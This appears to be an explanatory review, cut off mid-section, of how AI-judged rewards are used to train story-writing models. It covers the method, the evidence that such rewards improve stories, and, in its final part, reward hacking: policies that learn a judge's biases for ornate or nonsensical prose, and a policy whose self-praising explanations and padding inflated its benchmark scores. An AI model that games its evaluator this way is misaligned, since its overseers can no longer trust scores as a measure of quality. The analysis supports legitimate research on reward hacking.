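# AI-judged rewards for story generation: whether they improve stories, and how they can be gamed

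## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a reward for stories

A language model first learns to write by imitating existing text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes something and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that text like its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the model in training the policy. For stories, the score often comes from a second model. This can be a judge, a language model prompted to score a story or choose between two, or a reward model, trained on examples of preferences to score or compare texts.

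### Why stories need a judge

Reinforcement learning has brought its clearest gains in mathematics and programming, where a few lines of code can check an answer. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for such tasks with a rule: +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known one, −1 otherwise. A story has no known answer to compare it with. For example, one prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts and vote on the results, asks for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In one answer, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. In another, Satan wins his last fight with God, and the scene turns out to be a white room in an asylum. Both answers are valid, as are countless others. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for story judges, includes both stories and cites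 this openness as the reason stories can't be verified objectively.

Still, quality in fiction is not arbitrary. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research from the early 1980s in which expert readers largely agreed when ranking prose and poetry. If readers agree, their choices contain a pattern that a model might learn. The method's success depends on how much of that pattern the judge captures.

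During training, each of the thousands of stories the policy writes needs a verdict. AI judges can supply these verdicts faster and more cheaply than human readers. In *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), judge fees were about $60 for a whole training run with target story lengths of up to 4,000 words.

### Where AI feedback came from

AI feedback, meaning preference labels or scores that a model produces in place of a person, began with chat assistants. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) aimed to train an assistant at the company Anthropic to be harmless without asking people to label harmful replies. The researchers showed a language model a conversation with two possible replies and asked which was better according to a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16. They used the probabilities the model gave to the answers "A" and "B" as the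 label, which recorded how strongly it preferred one reply. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they kept 135,296 comparisons made by people. They trained one reward model on both sets, so AI feedback was combined with human feedback from the start.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Using summaries of Reddit posts and dialogue, they trained one policy on a reward model that had learned from human labels and another on a reward model that had learned from labels by PaLM 2, a Google language model. Human raters then compared each policy's outputs with those of a baseline trained only by imitation. For summaries, they preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time,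 a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. For helpful dialogue, they preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 63% of the time and the human-feedback policy 64% of the time. AI labels were estimated to cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted held-out human preferences about summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Yet the two reward models produced equally good policies, so accuracy on test pairs is only a rough guide to a reward's effect in training. We can learn only a limited amount about fiction from these results, because a rater can check a summary against the original post but has no such source for a story.

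The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one text over another with the probability that a model does. The results then depend on how closely the model's preferences match people's and on how its errors change what the policy learns. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback was first used for cheap preference labels, then for evaluation, and more recently for rewards based on written criteria in tasks that no program can check. Story writing is one of these tasks.

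### One prompt through the pipeline

For the twist-ending prompt, the policy writes a group of stories, say eight, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the stories differ. A judge or reward model evaluates them singly or in pairs, and a conversion rule turns its verdicts into one number per story. The training algorithm uses only these numbers, and doesn't directly use anything the judge writes about pacing or character. It raises the probability of the tokens in the stories with high numbers, lowers it for the rest, and moves on to the next prompt.

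The verdict in the middle of this loop can come from four kinds of scorer.

A **zero-shot judge** works from a prompt alone, with no special training for the task. In one variant, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had an off-the-shelf model rate each text from 1 to 10. They multiplied each score by the probability the model gave it, added up the results and rescaled the sum to between −1 and 1. If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the result is 7.5 before rescaling, which gives the policy a finer signal than whole numbers would.

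A zero-shot judge can also choose between two texts, but their order affects its choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries and asked again, their smallest labeller chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and their largest did so in 18%. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results.

A **rubric judge** scores text against a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as J(x, y, R), the judge's score for text y in answer to prompt x under rubric R. POLARIS, which applies this method to fiction, uses a rubric that awards up to 100 points for six merits, including narrative arc, depth of character and a distinctive voice. It deducts up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault, such as stock phrases, predictable plots and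 slips in point of view. Two open categories let the judge add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the list omits. Rajendhran and colleagues divide the total by 108, the highest possible score, so a story with 70 points of merit and 30 of fault gets 40/108, or 0.37. Simple code then deducts points for repetition and for missing the requested length.

A **scalar reward model** outputs one number per text. Developers train it on preference pairs, each of which consists of two texts for the same prompt and a label for the better one. In the benchmark by Fein and colleagues, forum votes supply the label, and the singer with the shampoo beats Satan in the asylum. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss:

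loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the model's scores for the two stories, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes that the chance of a reader preferring one story to the other depends only on the difference between their scores, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that the reader prefers the chosen story is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen story leads by 2 points, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly adjusts the scores to raise the chosen story relative to the rejected one.

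A **generative reward model** gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning first. Fein and colleagues trained one version to output only "A" or "B" and another to write out its reasoning before giving the letter. Jia and colleagues' model first writes criteria suited to the pair of texts, then a critique, then a score between 0 and 10 for each text. They also trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when it scored the preferred text higher and −1 when it scored that text lower.

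Developers may train a reward model even when an off-the-shelf judge is available, because a trained model can learn the taste of a particular set of readers and a small one takes little compute to run. Rajendhran and colleagues object that a model that gives a single score hides which qualities have improved and needs its own training pipeline. They also object that it goes stale, because as the policy changes, its stories become unlike those the reward model learned from. Lee and colleagues had the same worry about staleness, and their evidence partly supports it. On summaries, human raters preferred the policy trained with a direct judge to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, with a labeller of the same size in both cases. The first objection is weaker, since POLARIS must also add up its eighteen scores before the policy can learn from them, although its rubric does give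 developers a breakdown they can read.

### Who made the labels is a separate question

"Human feedback" and "AI feedback" describe who made the labels, not what form the reward takes, though people often talk about them as two kinds of reward. Almost any combination of labeler and reward form is possible.

| Work | Texts | Who made the preference labels | Form of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Dialogue | People (helpfulness), a model (harmlessness) | Scalar reward model |
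| Lee and colleagues, main comparison | Summaries, dialogue | People in one arm, a model in the other | Scalar reward model |
| Lee and colleagues, direct variant | Summaries, dialogue | Nobody | Zero-shot judge |
| Fein and colleagues | Stories | Reddit voters | Scalar and generative reward models |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Stories | Nobody; researchers wrote the rubric | Rubric judge |

Some systems use both human and AI labels. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained the generative reward model of their story-writing system, RLCS, on pairs labelled by professional screenwriters and on other pairs where several language models agreed on the label.

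Lee and colleagues held the form of the reward fixed and changed the labeller, so their result is about labels. Jia and colleagues compared a scalar with a generative reward model, but they also changed the training algorithm and gave the scalar model far more data, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's form. Bai and colleagues observe that even in ordinary human-feedback training, the reward comes from a model that learned from people's choices, not directly from people. When the policy and judge are the same model, as in one dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, the reward may also be affected by self-preference (a judge's tendency to rate its own or related models' text above equally good text from elsewhere).

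### GRPO: grading on a curve

The story-writing systems by Jia, Li, Rajendhran and their colleagues all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO compares the reward of each story with the rewards of the other stories for the same prompt. The result is the story's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that two of the eight twist-ending stories get a reward of +1 and the other six get −1. The mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5, so each +1 is 1.5 above the mean and each −1 is 0.5 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 2.25 + 6 × 0.25)/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.87. The two successful stories therefore each get an advantage of 1.5/0.87 = +1.73, and the other six each get −0.5/0.87 = −0.58. Each of the rare successes counts three times as much as each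 of the common failures, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

The policy update uses these numbers as weights. Every token in a winning story gets the same +1.73, whether it belongs to the decisive last line or is a weak adjective, because the judge gave one verdict on the whole story. The algorithm also limits how far one batch of stories can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the story. With a 20% limit, for instance, a token in a winning story gets no further push once that ratio reaches 1.2.

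The subtraction and division remove the absolute level of the scores. If a judge gave two stories 6.2 out of 10 and the other six 6.0, the advantages would be +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for scores of 9 and 2. Even if all eight stories are dull, any that score above the group's average get a positive advantage. When all eight scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt, and when they differ only by the judge's noise, the division magnifies the noise.

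Rajendhran and colleagues worried that learning would stall in this way as the policy's stories drew closer together in score, so they added a human-written story to each group of five. The judge scores it like the others, but its score doesn't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation. Its advantage has a reduced weight in the update, which rises from zero to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. The human story usually scores higher than the policy's own, especially early in training, so it keeps pushing the policy towards better stories than it currently writes.

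### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

The formula needs one reward per story, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two stories. Comparing every pair among the eight stories would take 28 comparisons per prompt. Jia and colleagues instead draw one story at random from the group as a temporary reference and compare the others with it. A story that beats the reference gets +1, and any other gets −1. The rewards in the worked example could come from two stories beating the reference and five losing to it. The reference gets the sixth −1 because it cannot beat itself.

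Li and colleagues use the same technique but give the reference a reward of 0. The mean is then −0.375 and the standard deviation 0.86, so the advantages become +1.60 for the two winners, −0.73 for the five losers and +0.44 for the reference. This seems fairer, since the reference beat five of its seven rivals and now gets a small positive advantage.

Jia and colleagues first considered using a good story from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy soon outgrows it, and then nearly everything the policy writes wins. A reference drawn from the current group improves along with the policy, but each story's advantage then depends partly on which story happens to be drawn. If the judge's choices form a consistent ranking, the reference in the example was the third-best story, and the fourth-best received an advantage of −0.58. Had the sixth-best story been the reference, five stories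 would have received +1, and the fourth-best would have had an advantage of +0.77. This luck should largely even out over many prompts, though within any one group the update can reward or punish a middling story.

Jia and colleagues also depart from plain GRPO in two ways. First, they use the +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation. They argue that the random choice of reference already makes the expected advantage zero. Second, they discard a prompt when the verdicts are too lopsided, meaning that the absolute value of the summed rewards exceeds 0.6 times the group size. For a group of eight, the limit is 4.8, so the example group, with a sum of −4, would be kept, but a group with one winner and seven losers, with a sum of −6, would be discarded. The filter guards against a reference that is unusually strong or weak, or that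 has some surface feature the judge overreacts to.

### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

A reward can also steer the output without training the writing model. In best-of-n, a model writes n candidates for a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Fein and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranked them with their scalar reward model. Best-of-n doesn't change the writing model, so it can only find stories that the model could already write, and it requires generating n stories for every prompt. Training is done once and changes what the model tends to write from then on.

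That greater freedom is also a danger, because a policy in training can move a long way from the model it started as. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

KL(policy ‖ starting model) = average of log(p_policy(y) / p_start(y)) over texts y that the policy writes

Here p_policy(y) and p_start(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. If they agree on every text, the divergence is zero. If the policy's stories are on average ones that it now finds much likelier than the starting model did, the divergence is large. With a KL penalty, the training objective subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward. Lee and colleagues maximise

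(1 − β) × reward − β × KL

with β at 0.05. The GRPO objective that Jia and colleagues set out contains a similar term. A story then has to earn its strangeness: the further it lies from anything the starting model would have written, the more reward it needs to be worth learning.

Lee and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly although the language is poor or unnatural. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the judge instead of producing better work. A related problem is over-optimisation, which means pushing a reward so far that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The penalty is a crude way to limit either problem because it applies to every departure from the starting model and does not distinguish a change that improves the prose from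 an equally large one that exploits the judge. Li and colleagues limit drift in another way during the story-writing stage, by mixing imitation of excerpts from published novels into the reward training.

Researchers disagree about how these rewards affect fiction. Some think the rewards make stories better, while others think they mainly teach the model to please its judge. A third group thinks the rewards improve stories only when the judge is tied in some way to the choices of human readers.

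## The case that AI-judged rewards improve stories

Many people who can't write a good short story can still tell which of two drafts is better. The case for AI-judged rewards starts from the idea that the same is true of language models. If a model recognises a good draft more reliably than it writes one, its verdicts contain information that its writing doesn't yet use, and training on those verdicts should teach it to use that information. Researchers can also collect a verdict on every story in a training run. In studies that showed the results to people, readers have mostly preferred the trained model's stories.

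On this view, the judge doesn't have to be right every time. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes mostly cancel out and the model still learns from what the judge gets right. The argument fails if the mistakes lean in one direction, for example if the judge usually picks the longer story, because the model learns that bias too.

### Judging is easier than writing

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, turned the first step of the argument into something they could measure, which they call the generation-verification gap. Let G be the average quality, from 0 to 1, of a single story by a model. Let V(N) be the average quality of the story that the model picks as the best of N stories it has written for the same prompt. The model has a gap if, for some N,

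V(N) − G > 0

Suppose a model's stories score 0.50 on average, and the ones it picks as the best of eight average 0.60, a gap of 0.10. Best-of-n sampling can already produce those better stories. The aim of training is to make stories like them typical of the model's first attempts.

Motwani and colleagues looked for the gap in two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, then compared the chosen story with five held-out stories for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when N was only two. Their win rate rose with N and was higher for the larger model at every N.

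GPT-5.2 was the judge of quality in this experiment, so the result shows only that a small model's choices tend to agree with a large model's. Both models could give high scores to stories that readers wouldn't like. In *StoryAlign* (2026), best-of-n selection also generally picked better stories, using a reward model trained partly on human preferences.

The second step, that AI judges can supply verdicts in bulk, is easier to accept. Motwani and colleagues went on to train the 4B model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. For each prompt, the judge compares every pair in a group of eight stories on each criterion of a rubric. With 13 criteria, the 28 pairs need 364 verdicts per prompt, in a run of more than 1,000 steps, which is more than any panel of readers could deliver. The researchers used no human labels and no stronger model during training.

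### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

Li and colleagues put much more work into the judge for RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), an Alibaba system. The policy writes the next part of a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. The judge is a generative reward model that analyses two continuations and then chooses one.

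According to the main text of Li and colleagues' paper, professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories and marked the better one in each, without giving reasons. The researchers wanted the reward model to reason before choosing, so they had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, write analyses of the pairs. Gemini judged each pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders. The researchers kept an analysis only if Gemini chose the same story both times and the screenwriter had chosen it too. They first trained the reward model to imitate the analyses of the roughly 1,400 pairs that remained.

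Li and colleagues used the other pairs, where Gemini had contradicted itself or the screenwriter, for reinforcement learning. The reward model wrote its own analysis and received +1 if it then chose the screenwriter's favourite and −1 if it didn't. They also added pairs that no person had labelled, but only if several models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all chose the same story whichever story came first. This filter removes verdicts that depend on order, but not a bias that all the models share, because a shared bias also makes them agree.

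The researchers then weighted the rewards by how confident the reward model was. They measured this by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. An output counts as confident if its entropy is no higher than the median for the batch. A confident mistake gets a reward of −1.5, since it suggests a consistent error, while an unconfident mistake gets −1. An unconfident success gets +1.5, since it may have been luck and needs reinforcing. A confident success gets only +0.5, because the model has little left to learn from it.

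Li and colleagues tested the judge on 500 further pairs labelled by screenwriters. The 32B version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 62.0% for Claude, neither of which had special training. Even the 7B version reached 64.5%. Imitation alone had brought the 32B version to 63.1%, so reinforcement learning added about five points.

A scalar reward model of the same size reached only 54.1%, little better than chance. The scalar model in the RLCS experiments may have been a weak one, which would also make the story results look better than they should. Jia and colleagues found that a scalar reward model did better than a generative one on their own Chinese creative-writing pairs, 64.7% to 57.5%, although their scalar model was trained on far more data.

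### What annotators preferred

To build the story-writing model, Li and colleagues started with a 72B Qwen model that had already been trained further on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They trained it to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each paired with a background, outline and character profiles that language models had inferred from the text. They then trained the resulting model with rewards from the judge. Human annotators compared RLCS stories with those of three rivals on 300 new prompts.

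| RLCS compared with | RLCS preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Training with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

With 300 prompts, margins this wide are very unlikely to be luck. The result against Gemini is especially interesting because the judge learned from analyses Gemini wrote. If training had only passed on Gemini's taste and habits, we might expect stories about as good as Gemini's own. Still, RLCS had specialised in this kind of task, while Gemini was a general assistant working from a prompt.

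The 72.4% also reflects more than the judge's contribution. The policy kept imitating published novels during the reward stage, so it had more practice on good prose than its starting model. In a narrower and more informative test, Li and colleagues trained another version with the same optimisation method but with the scalar reward model in place of the generative one. Annotators preferred the full system in 62.7% of comparisons, so changing the judge changed the stories in a way that people noticed.

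Annotators also preferred the full system to a version without the entropy weights in 58.9% of comparisons. This result is hard to interpret because the weights depend on whether an output is correct, which makes sense for a verdict that can match a screenwriter's label but not for a story. Perhaps a story counts as correct if it beats the reference story, but Li and colleagues don't explain whether it does, and their printed algorithm for the story-writing stage doesn't include the weights.

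### What RLCS leaves unclear

The biggest problem is that Li and colleagues describe their training labels in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they say that screenwriters provided more than 4,000 labels, which were used in both stages of the judge's training. In Appendix B.1, they first say that models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude annotated the preference data. They then say that human judgements were used, but only in the imitation stage, and that the reinforcement learning stage used pairs on which models agreed.

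If screenwriters made most of the labels, RLCS shows what a judge can do after learning from skilled readers. If models made most of them, it shows that verdicts that models agree on may be enough on their own, which is a much bolder claim. Only the 500 test pairs have a clear origin, because the main text and the appendix both attribute them to screenwriters.

Li and colleagues also call their story comparison large-scale, but they don't report how many annotators took part, who they were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which system had written each story. The percentages in the table don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 300, so there was probably more than one verdict per prompt, though Li and colleagues don't confirm this. The annotators also rated the stories from 1 to 12 for coherence, creativity and engagement, but the paper doesn't include these ratings,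 so we can't tell whether people preferred the stories for their imagination or for following the outline.

Li and colleagues also don't control for story length. Their paper includes a chart in which the reward model's responses shrink during training from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500, which they take as a sign that good storytelling doesn't need to be wordy. But those responses are analyses of stories, so the chart doesn't show how long the stories themselves are. If RLCS wrote longer stories than its rivals, some of its wins could come from that.

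Finally, annotators saw stories from only one point in training, so these results don't show whether the stories would have kept improving with more training or had already started to get worse.

### Two more tests on fiction

The human test by Motwani and colleagues fills some of these gaps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of short stories, one from the trained 4B model and one from its starting model, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and also favored its stories on the six other criteria they rated. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had picked independently at random, choosing the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, so they were responding to real differences between the stories.

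It is striking that such a weak judge was enough. The judge was the same 4B model that wrote the worse stories, though using a copy of the policy does raise the question of self-preference. Motwani and colleagues put much of the success down to how they used it. A story's reward under one criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. The researchers started with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps, each time giving the newest criterion half the weight and dividing the other half equally among the rest. With five criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/8. A story that beats five of its seven rivals on the newest criterion, and three of seven on each older one, gets

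1/2 × 5/7 + 4 × 1/8 × 3/7 = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

The rubric is meant to change before the policy learns to exploit it. The annotators didn't test whether this helps, because they saw only stories from the trained model and its starting model. GPT-5.2 compared the new method with a policy trained on a fixed rubric and preferred the new method's stories 71.4% of the time. But the changing rubric may not be the main reason for the gain. When the researchers kept the pairwise comparisons but used the whole rubric from the start, GPT-5.2 still preferred the trained policy's stories to its starting model's 69.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full method.

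GPT-5.2's 73.9% is close to the annotators' 70.5%, which is some reassurance about using models to measure progress. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, the trained model beat its starting model in 69.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, 65.4% by DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% by Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude gave the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the starting model, 40.0 versus 40.8.

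The method helped larger models more, which supports the idea that models gain more when they are better judges. The trained 0.6B model had a 54.6% win rate against its starting version, compared with 75.2% for the 14B model. Switching from the 4B model to an untrained 8B model would still have improved stories more than training the 4B model did. Training raised the 4B model's win rate against the untrained 8B model from 12.1% to 40.0%.

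*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter stories. Its model receives a five-sentence story with one event changed and rewrites the ending to fit. In one example, Kimmy is on her way to Paris with her classmates, and the changed event is a plane crash that kills everyone on board. A model trained to imitate human-written endings kept the crash but wrote that the children then visited museums and churches. The model trained with a judge wrote that the wreckage was found at the bottom of the ocean.

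The reward came from Selene, a small open model made for evaluating text. Its prompt used the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a narrative moves from a stable situation through a disruption, someone's recognition of it and an attempt to repair it, to a new stable situation. Endings that completed more of these stages scored higher. Liu and colleagues took two precautions missing from the RLCS paper. They penalised any retelling more than three times as long as the original, and they used a different judge, Gemini-3-Flash, for the final evaluation, so that the policy couldn't improve its final scores just by learning Selene's quirks.

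Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash score each story from 1 to 3 on logic, rational connection between events, and completeness, and used the lowest of the three as the story's quality score. For a policy based on Meta's Llama, the average quality score rose from 2.08 before training to 2.55 after, compared with 2.26 for imitation training and 2.81 for human-written endings. Two other policies also improved and scored higher than their imitation-trained versions.

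In the human check, one annotator compared stories from the judge-trained and imitation-trained Llama models on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the judge-trained model 72% of the time. With so few prompts, the true rate could be between about 58% and 83%. The annotator was also an author of the paper, though not involved in the modelling. The imitation-trained model was easy to beat, since its endings often contradicted the crash or equivalent event. Still, the result shows that training with a judge can get a model to follow through the consequences of an event, which is a small part of storytelling.

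### Does the kind of judge matter?

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues on summaries, people preferred a policy trained with a direct judge to one trained with a reward model. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for a more creative task in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*. They trained a 7B Qwen model to write short Chinese greetings, such as New Year wishes or congratulations on a new car, rather than stories.

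To train a scalar reward model, the researchers set up a debate between several copies of a language model. One copy argued for a greeting and another argued against it, with popular greetings as examples. A third weighed the arguments and a fourth checked the third's reasoning. When one greeting compared an operation to a spring breeze, the first copy praised the poetic image and the second objected that it made light of surgery. The debate needed both sides. On 2,000 greetings, half with high rates of clicks and copying by users and half with low rates, the full debate sorted 87.6% correctly. Without the argument against, it approved every greeting and so sorted only 50% correctly. The researchers used the debates to label 7,896 preference pairs.

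The prompt for the direct judge came from a contest between two models. One wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and the other tried to catch them. Both revised their strategies along the way, and labelled examples were used to correct the detector's mistakes. With the refined prompt, the judge gives each greeting a 1 or a 0, and it classified 85.5% of the test greetings correctly.

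Wei and colleagues drew on a pool of 22 trained raters, made up of employees and graduate interns who worked separately from the research team. The raters scored greetings from 1 to 3 on five qualities, including creativity and emotional effect, and a greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. These are the pass rates for ordinary requests, which excluded common festivals:

| Training of the 7B model | Greetings that passed |
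|---|---|
| None for this task | 53.8% |
| Imitation | 86.2% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 91.2% |
| Imitation, then refined judge | 90.2% |
| Refined judge alone | 92.4% |

Training with the refined judge raised the share of greetings that human raters passed from 53.8% to 92.4% without any imitation training, whereas training with the reward model failed to converge unless imitation came first. There is also little sign that the policy had fooled the refined judge, which passed 93.4% of its greetings, only one point more than the human raters did.

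Wei and colleagues conclude that the refined judge was the better reward, but its lead over the reward model in pass rate was only 1.2 percentage points, and 0.4 points for common festival greetings. Over nine in ten greetings passed, so pass rates can show little difference between good systems. The raters' average scores favour the refined judge more clearly, with 2.65 out of 3 for creativity compared with 2.42. Greetings have no plot or characters to keep consistent, so these results apply only partly to fiction.

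### When higher scores mean worse writing

Jia and colleagues trained models for Chinese writing in general, including literary pieces, essays and workplace texts. Their results support the view that AI-judged rewards improve stories, but also show a need for care in measuring improvement.

Two policies started from the same model, which had no instruction training. One learned from a scalar reward model, and some of its responses became unreadable gibberish early in training. It also learned to write at length and to explain how well its own text met the request, two habits that reward models tend to encourage. These explanations made up 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero, the policy that learned from the pairwise generative reward model. The scalar-trained policy's responses were 45% longer on average than Writing-Zero's.

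Yet the gibberish-prone policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, an automated public benchmark, ahead of Writing-Zero at 8.29 and the starting model at 6.89. On a second test, Writing-Zero came first with 3.84, followed by the gibberish-prone policy with 2.83 and the starting model with 1.23. Another reward model, trained on human annotations of earlier responses to the same requests, scored this second test. Jia and colleagues report that its scores matched human judgements well, so its ranking is more believable than WritingBench's.

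Unfortunately, people never rated Writing-Zero itself. The human evaluation covered a related model, Writing-R1, which used the same reward but started from a model that had already learned to write by imitation. On 166 requests, people rated Writing-R1 better than that starting model 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. The improvement is reliable, but people didn't notice it in most cases.

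Human evaluators preferred Writing-R1 to a version trained with the scalar reward model 28 times, preferred the other version 18 times, and rated the two about the same 120 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur about 18% of the time. The human results confirm that training with a judge improved the writing, but they don't establish that the generative reward model improved it more than the scalar one did.

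### Which gains people confirmed

People confirmed the gains in the first six rows below, but only a model has confirmed those in the last three. The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because a 70% win rate against a weak opponent can be less impressive than 55% against a strong one.

| Work | Task | Source of labels or rewards | Evaluator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RLCS | Story continuations | Screenwriters and several models, in unclear proportions | People, number not given | Preferred to starting model in 72.4% of comparisons, to scalar-reward training in 66.8%, to Gemini-2.5-Pro in 59.1% |
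| Motwani and colleagues | Short fiction | Frozen copy of the starting model, with a rubric | Three professional annotators | Preferred to starting model in 70.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | New endings for five-sentence stories | Selene, a small judge | One annotator, an author of the paper | Preferred to imitation training in 72% |
| Wei and colleagues, refined judge | Short Chinese greetings | Judge with an adversarially refined prompt | Raters from a pool of 22 | Pass rate up from 53.8% to 92.4% |
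| Wei and colleagues, reward model | Short Chinese greetings | Debates between copies of a model | Raters from a pool of 22 | Pass rate up from 86.2% after imitation to 91.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, Writing-R1 | General Chinese writing | Reward model trained on in-house preference pairs | People, number not given | 47 better, 106 the same and 13 worse than starting model |
| Jia and colleagues, Writing-Zero | General Chinese writing | Reward model trained on in-house preference pairs | Separate reward model | Score up from 1.23 to 3.84 |
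| Motwani and colleagues, against a fixed rubric | Short fiction | Frozen copy of the starting model, with a rubric | GPT-5.2 | Preferred in 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, against the starting Llama model | New endings for five-sentence stories | Selene, a small judge | Gemini-3-Flash | Quality up from 2.08 to 2.55 out of 3 |

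## The case that they teach a model to please its judge

In the tests described so far, people mostly preferred the trained model's stories to a rival's. Sceptics of AI-judged rewards can accept these results. They worry that the model also learned its judge's particular tastes, as a writer who sends a thousand drafts to the same editor learns a good deal about what that editor likes along with something about good prose.

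Their argument has two premises. A judge rewards some features that only resemble good prose, and training strengthens whatever earns reward, since the algorithm uses only the scores. If both are true, the model will acquire those features whether or not readers value them, unless something else in the training prevents it. Each premise needs its own evidence. A judge can overrate a feature without affecting the model, if the model never produces that feature during training. Even very efficient training does no harm if the judge is sound.

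### How a small bias becomes a habit

Suppose a judge scores eight stories on a ten-point scale and adds a point to any story with an ornate metaphor, such as silence pooling or light whispering. Four stories have one and four don't. On merit, the stories in each set deserve 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the judge gives the ornate ones 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean score is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.22. Under GRPO, the ornate stories get advantages of −0.82, 0, +0.82 and +1.63, which average +0.41, while the plain stories average −0.41.

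This judge never scores a worse story above a better one, although it gives equal scores to three pairs that differ in merit. The update still makes ornate metaphors more likely. Real merits also vary from prompt to prompt, since a twist that improves one story can ruin another. An ornate metaphor gets an extra point on every prompt, so its small advantage adds up over thousands of them.

The KL penalty offers less protection here than we might expect, because it should stop a model from writing complete nonsense long before it stops a mannerism. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, one point on a ten-point scale adds about 0.21 to the training objective. Making a phrase three times as likely adds a penalty of at most 0.05 × log 3 = 0.055 in a story that contains it, so an extra point from the judge is worth almost four times the penalty. For a sentence of near-gibberish in which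 twenty tokens each have to become twenty times as likely, the penalty is 0.05 × 20 × log 20 = 3.0, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible rewards.

### A taste for literary nonsense

The best-known evidence that judges reward imitations of good prose comes from Christoph Heilig, who leads a research group on early Christian stories at LMU Munich (LMU interview, *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones*, 2025). In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Heilig argued that the model's prose looked literary but often made no sense. He suspected that OpenAI had optimised the model to write what other language models rate highly, which made its prose less coherent to people.

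Heilig then tested the models as judges. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a news agency report from March 2026, describes his experiments on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then the newest. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He made the text increasingly far-fetched by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models many times to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

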